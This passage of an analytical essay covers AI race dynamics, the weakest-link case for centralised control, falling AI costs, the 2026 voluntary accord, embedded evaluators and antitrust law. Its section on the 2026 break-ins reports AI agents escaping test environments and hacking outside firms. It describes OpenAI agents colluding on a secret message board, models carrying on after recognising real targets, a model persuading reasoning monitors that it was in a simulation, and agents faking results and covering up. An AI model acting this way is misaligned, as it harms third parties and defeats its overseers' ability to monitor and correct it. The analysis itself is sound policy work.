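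In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts. Such a rule makes one careless company more dangerous, because other companies may relax their safeguards in response.

### What one company can achieve alone

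Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much competition speeds up frontier AI development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes into capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Requiring each company to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the September accord between AI companies and the White House will not slow the race.

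Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race as hard as the scenario assumes. The model therefore cannot show how hard real companies race. It is more useful for comparing restraint by one company with restraint by all. In the model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule depends on binding every company.

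A common rule still doesn't have to come from an authority. Gan finds that companies would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, however, companies publish late and keep much of their research private.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, which Lifland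 thinks is a slight underestimate.

The estimate is weak evidence that acting alone achieves almost nothing, because Anthropic delayed one large training run while its smaller-scale research continued (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and this has a larger modelled effect even though each wait is shorter than the six-week delay. If developers did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates that the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

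If postponing the training run sets Anthropic back by only a few days, its experience cannot show whether a company that slowed down much more would lose its competitive position.

An earlier decision is a better test. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later said this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Yet Anthropic still had the highest-scoring model in November. OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 and remained near the front.

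A leader can therefore slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts. Among American companies, that is a few months at most, while Amodei wants an extra year or two and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A company with no lead has even less room to slow down. This is good evidence that a company acting alone cannot produce a long slowdown, though it is not evidence that no company can slow down at all.

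Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because they learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American advances, train on the outputs of American models or buy the same data later at lower prices. If American companies slowed down together, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both points weaken the argument that any slowdown requires a worldwide authority. They apply much less to a single American company slowing down alone, because its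 American rivals do their own frontier research.

Anthropic's delay had another weakness. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see it start. Rivals cannot reward restraint that they cannot observe. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of one-off decisions.

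### Competition on safety

One reply to the race argument is that companies also compete to be safe, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a careful company can attract recruits, that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and that published risk analyses help the public judge the industry. In the repeated game, customers and recruits who prefer a careful company increase the reward for restraint and reduce the temptation to cheat.

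There is some evidence that competition can push AI companies toward safer practices. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But admitting evaluators is a small concession compared with delaying a model. Customers can reward a company for a safer product, but they can less easily reward it for holding off on building a better one.

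Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. Amodei wants legislation as well as competition. Competition on safety can spread good practices, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce a long delay.

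### Companies that ask others to slow them

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed several criticisms of the July statement that it thought had merit, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere. After Anthropic called in June for a way to pause development together, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere.

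AI developers' behaviour so far cannot show whether they truly want everyone to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer who does want this will still race until the others agree to stop, and so will one who only wants to look responsible.

A company doesn't have to be greedy to continue. In an example with made-up odds, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. To that company, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But every company can believe this about itself. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such beliefs are a form of enmity, which makes the race more dangerous.

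The critics are right that companies could do more without waiting for a law. A company could promise a specific limit on its research that takes effect once named rivals accept the same limit and let outsiders check it. If the rivals refused, the company would give up almost nothing, and the public would know who had refused. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge in June, which applied only if every rival did the same, as one Anthropic would never have to keep. That criticism is fair, because any single rival could block such a pledge, but a promise that depended on only two or three leading rivals would be harder to dismiss. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

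In June, OpenAI gave a different reason for involving governments, arguing that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This reason would apply even if companies cooperated. The firms that pace successfully in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they would accept any risk that pays well enough. Real companies that kept an agreement might likewise choose a speed that suited them but was too dangerous for everyone else. A public authority might then be necessary to set the limit, even if the companies needed nobody to enforce it.

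## Whether one failure among many developers is enough to require central control

Having many developers could be dangerous even if all of them worked carefully and none raced. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping control and doing worldwide damage, each extra developer adds another chance of disaster, however careful the others are. This weakest-link argument favours having very few developers, or an authority that can stop any of them.

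Suppose each of n developers has probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, the risk is 1% for one developer, 4.9% for five and 39.5% for fifty.

Risk also accumulates over time in the same way. If p is 1% per year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 39.5% after ten years with five developers, or after fifty years with one. Merging developers therefore delays the danger but does not remove it, unless p also falls. To keep the total risk at 1% over the original period, each of five developers would need to reduce p to about 0.2%, and each of fifty to about 0.02%.

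### When more developers do not mean more risk

The formula assumes that failures are independent. If all developers rely on the same flawed safety method, they may all fail for the same reason, and the risk is 1% whether there are one or fifty. Reality probably lies in between. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the risk with five developers is about 3%.

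The formula also assumes that p stays the same when the number of developers changes. A monopoly with a p of 5% is no safer than five rivals with a p of 1% each, whose combined risk is 4.9%. A monopoly might well be careless, since its customers cannot leave and outsiders have no other developer to compare it with. But rivals may also be careless if they race, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When the risks are small, merging n developers makes the world safer only if the merged project's p is less than about n times each rival's.

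Finally, the formula assumes that nobody can contain a failure. Suppose each other developer's systems have an independent chance c of stopping one. A failure then becomes a catastrophe only if all n − 1 of them fail to stop it, so the total risk is roughly n × p × (1 − c)^(n − 1). Adding one more developer lowers this risk when c is above 1/(n + 1), which is 50% for a second developer and about 17% for a sixth.

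| Assumption, with p = 1% | One developer | Five | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Half the risk has a shared cause | 1% | 3.0% | 22.6% |
| All the risk has a shared cause | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each other developer has a 30% chance of containing a failure | 1% | 1.2% | Almost 0% |

The last row is optimistic for fifty developers, because similar defences would often miss the same attack. Containment also fails if attacking is much easier than defending. In that case, a well-behaved system may be unable to stop a dangerous one that arrives three months later.

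More developers also make more attempts at solving the safety problem. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A success benefits everyone only if the developer shares the method, which may be commercially valuable, and the others adopt it before any of them fails badly.

### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. None of the break-ins was catastrophic, but they provide evidence about how often developers lose control of an agent and whether the causes are the same.

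OpenAI's failure was the largest. The company had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company had also missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. When a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, staff decided that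 the test did not need to stop.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its model Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later found a seventh run that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

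One in 23,500 is a low rate, but Anthropic ran so many tests that a few break-ins were to be expected. This suggests that n should count risky runs, not companies. If five companies merged and the new project did as many runs as they had, with the same care, it would have as many chances to fail. A merger reduces this risk only if it leads to fewer dangerous runs or better precautions.

Most of the known break-ins share a cause. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by an outside company called Irregular. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that the same problem let a Meta model break into an outside service, and that OpenAI also had an incident through Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's Gemini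 broke into three companies in May, and Irregular called this "the same issue" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

One supplier's mistake thus led to break-ins by the models of four competing developers. Treating these as four independent failures would exaggerate the danger of having four developers. The episode also shows a risk of centralised checking, because a tester that everyone uses can pass its mistakes on to everyone. But correcting that tester's setup protects all its clients at once.

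Other incidents had different causes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after the institute deliberately gave it access. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that in October, agents in a test involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff.

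The models also behaved differently once they reached real systems. Gemini stopped in all three cases, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. Better training may therefore lower p without changing the number of developers. However, 30% is still high, and models may behave differently outside a simulation.

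The known cases are probably an undercount. Google did not think its incidents warranted public disclosure, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes a member of Congress complaining that reporting is still voluntary. In May, before most of these break-ins became public, the research organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the same four companies acted against their users' intentions. These included escapes from test environments, faked results and attempted cover-ups, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

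All four companies had at least one small break-in within a year, so a lone developer working the same way would probably have had one too. The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also thinks it would be wrong to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. If he is right that the problem is industry-wide, that strengthens the case for safety rules that cover every developer and weakens the case for having fewer developers.

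### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors on the race model, made a broader argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey balls are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

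Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, the few who did would be able to.

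Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause mass destruction. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

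The weakest-link formula shows why he worries about access. Suppose each person who can use a black ball has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The risk that at least one of them uses it is about 1% if ten thousand people have access, and about 63% if a million do.

Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could be thorough enough. That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Policing would have to stop individuals before they acted, which might require surveillance of nearly everyone. Global governance would restrain states, for example if a new weapon gave each of them a reason to strike first. Policing might also require global governance, because one country that refused to police its people could endanger all the others.

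Bostrom's argument for central control depends on the urn containing a black ball, which he does not claim to know. He also warns that the powers needed to protect a vulnerable world could support a global tyranny. His argument requires control of more than AI developers, because one careful developer could make the discovery and the danger would then grow as other people became able to use it. In the weakest-link argument, the danger grows with the number of organisations building AI, so an authority could limit it by supervising them.

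### Defence and resilience

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that societies should shift the balance from attack towards defence by speeding up technologies such as secure software, clean indoor air and faster vaccines. People who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped local self-government survive. He also thinks a single body in control of advanced AI would be a serious danger in itself.

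In the formula, defences lower the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe. If they kept nine failures in ten from becoming catastrophes, fifty developers would pose about the same risk as five without defences. They would also work against failures by developers that no regulator can reach.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready in time and suggested, as a fallback, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies approved them each week. That would centralise control of computing power, although he wants the bodies to share that control.

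The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject restrictions on access more firmly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few approved organisations would require ever more intrusive controls as the technology spreads. It would also make everyone dependent on those organisations, so one failure could do more harm. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. The best place to stop an AI-written phishing email, for example, is often the recipient's email system, because a request for a harmless-looking message does not show how somebody will use it.

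Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to notice harms and adapt. If AI improves itself much faster than that, defences may come too late. Resilience also doesn't help after a disaster that society can't recover from. Bostrom's argument is about such cases, so the disagreement depends largely on whether they are realistic.

The 2026 break-ins partly support both sides. Anthropic found that its models mostly got in through basic weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, which ordinary security could have fixed. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, but only after about an hour, when 15 real systems had already run it. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, which suggests that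 victims often cannot respond.

Using AI to catch other AI has a weakness too, because the monitored model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model persuaded them that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would reliably catch such behaviour. METR had similar trouble when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The models it used for analysis resembled those that had carried out the attack, and the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed them, according to The Indian Express. If rival developers' systems are all easy to fool in the same way, they may be worse at containing failures than the formula suggests.

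### How long control of a few developers could last

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

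Suppose a dangerous task, such as running a huge swarm of agents for a cyberattack, costs a billion dollars when it first becomes possible, and the cost then falls 13-fold a year. The task would cost a million dollars after about 2.7 years, since 13^2.7 ≈ 1,000, and a thousand dollars after another 2.7 years.

The rate at which costs fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those two points and then continues at the lower rate, a thousandfold fall still takes about 2.7 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, based on two mathematics tests.

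| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, new capabilities | 1.6 years |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500 test | 2.2 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.5 years |
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024 test | 5.9 years |

These figures are for the cost of running models, not training them. A model that cost a billion dollars to train will not necessarily cost a million to reproduce 2.7 years later. But people who already have a model's weights, because its developer released them or somebody stole them, only have to pay to run it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to real tasks,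 which may need expertise, equipment or materials that AI does not make cheaper.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Defenders can use a better model for the same money. This helps most where a better model can cancel out an attacker's advantage, such as by finding software flaws before attackers do. It helps much less against easy nukes, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough.

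Meanwhile, staying at the frontier is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at about 90 times its 2023 rate. An authority that supervised a handful of companies might therefore control the newest capabilities for many years, while losing control of each older one.

Such an authority could still give defenders a head start of months or a few years. That may be enough to repair software, but defences against an engineered disease could take longer to build. If no defence is possible, supervising a few developers only delays the danger. Preventing it would require controls on everyone who could use the capability, or on the chips they would need.

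## Whether companies can coordinate without a government

If the leading AI companies could restrain one another for years with no government above them, it would seriously weaken the claim that several developers need a common authority. This would be the strongest counterexample, and in autumn 2026 the companies began to provide evidence on whether they can do it.

Companies can coordinate loosely through voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law requires. They can coordinate more tightly through industry self-regulation, in which they write shared rules and enforce them on one another, usually through a body they fund. Either can form part of polycentric governance, alongside courts, auditors and states. But some private arrangements do not count against the weak form of the claim, since a single inspectorate centralises checking even if companies run it.

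### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 has the official title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company promised four layers of control:

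- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They must also keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

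The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls that worked as designed could therefore pass. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public promise as deception.

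Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, defended the accord as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Critics think it is already time to do so. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms: press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

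The accord also does not clearly show that companies can coordinate without a government. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to take its latest models offline in June because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on them, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. When the companies signed the accord three months later, they all knew what the government could do without a new law, and it is impossible to say whether they would have signed without that knowledge.

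### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight similar promises, which 16 companies eventually made. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* included testing by outside experts before major releases, sharing information about dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues.

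*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rates the 16 companies against a detailed scoring guide based on their commitments, using public evidence of what each had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

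The study measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't report doing so would have scored badly. The figures are therefore limited as evidence about safety, but more useful for judging coordination, because companies have no reason to match a rival's precaution if they can't see it.

Companies have also cooperated without any government asking them to. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so neither company had to delay anything. But no laboratory paused when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The cases are few, but they suggest that companies cooperate readily when they give up little and much less readily when they would lose time.

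### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the most serious attempt so far to let outsiders check companies' promises. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

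Sam Altman promised the same employee-like access at OpenAI in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
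| Transluce | Look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after the main training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training runs to find faults |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. It can also ask its assessors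 to delay publication.

thezvi welcomes the scheme, since nobody forced OpenAI to adopt it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff who have not been cleared in advance cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI knows about it. This could deter the very employees who have most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

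The deeper weakness is that the evaluators have access only as long as the companies allow it. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. If either company ended its arrangement, it would face bad publicity and perhaps retaliation from rivals, but no federal penalty. OpenAI could also end Apollo's access by letting the four months run out.

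Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. These concerns don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they do give rivals and the public a reason to want an inspector the company did not choose.

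Still, the arrangements show that several organisations can share the work of checking. If access improved, rivals could learn a good deal about one another's conduct without a central inspectorate. The speed of detection would remain a problem, because in the repeated game an agreement near the end of a race survives only if the players discover cheating within about a month.

### Ostrom's conditions

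The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, with neither a state managing them nor private owners dividing them up. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Frontier AI meets some of them:

1. Everyone knows who belongs. The accord has six signatories, none of them Chinese, and no rule about who must join as new developers reach the frontier. Open models blur the boundary further, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them.
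2. The rules suit local conditions and share costs fairly. Each company designs its own controls, so they should suit its products. The cost of an audit, however, is heavier for a small developer.
3. The people whom the rules bind can help change them. The companies can do this at the regular meetings that the accord provides for.
4. Monitors are members of the group or answer to it. An embedded evaluator depends for access on the company it inspects, and has no duty to that company's rivals.
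5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. The accord has no penalties.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. If Google believed that Meta's controls were inadequate, nobody could decide who was right.
7. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules. The White House does, but antitrust law may not.
8. Large systems are built in layers. Company teams and board committees work beneath the accord, but no layer above it connects American companies to those abroad.

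The lack of penalties matters most. Companies could create some, such as naming offenders publicly or excluding them from joint safety research. Since Nvidia is a signatory and developers need chips, a more drastic penalty might be to cut off an offender's supply. But a joint refusal to supply a company can break antitrust law.

Ostrom's communities also relied on more authority than "self-government" may suggest. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half the fine. Elsewhere, farmers monitored each other, because each one waiting for water had a reason to watch the farmer ahead. Her work is therefore good evidence that groups can manage without a distant state, but weaker evidence that they can manage without any common body.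 An AI industry that copied Törbel would have an inspector with the power to fine companies.

Villagers who overgrazed the pasture also ruined their own livelihood, whereas an AI catastrophe would mainly hurt people outside the companies. An arrangement among AI developers could therefore meet all eight conditions and still allow too much risk to everyone else.

### What antitrust law allows

The seventh condition also bears on whether centralised coordination is "unavoidable" in the dependence sense. If companies need the government's permission to restrain themselves, they cannot do entirely without the government.

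Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning automatically and without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are condemned per se, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

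Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits from states that federal officials do not control.

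The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, the risk is severe. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test can still hold back another company's product.

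| What companies do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of threats and software flaws | Usually allowed |
| Test models or research safety together, while each sets its own timetable | Usually allowed, with partial protection by statute |
| Slow down separately, without an agreement | Allowed |
| Let a shared auditor trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| Agree to slow down or stop | Possibly illegal per se |
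| Stop because a law requires it | Allowed |

The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also create legal trouble, because they help to prove that an agreement exists. If one company offers to accept a limit on condition that named rivals accept it too, their acceptance could complete an illegal agreement. Common safety standards can also be illegal. aicentral notes in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps to set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

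The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can structure safety talks properly in the meantime. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

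Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In 2014 the department and the FTC stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But that statement covered information such as malware signatures, and companies that discuss release dates or training budgets are much closer to fixing output.

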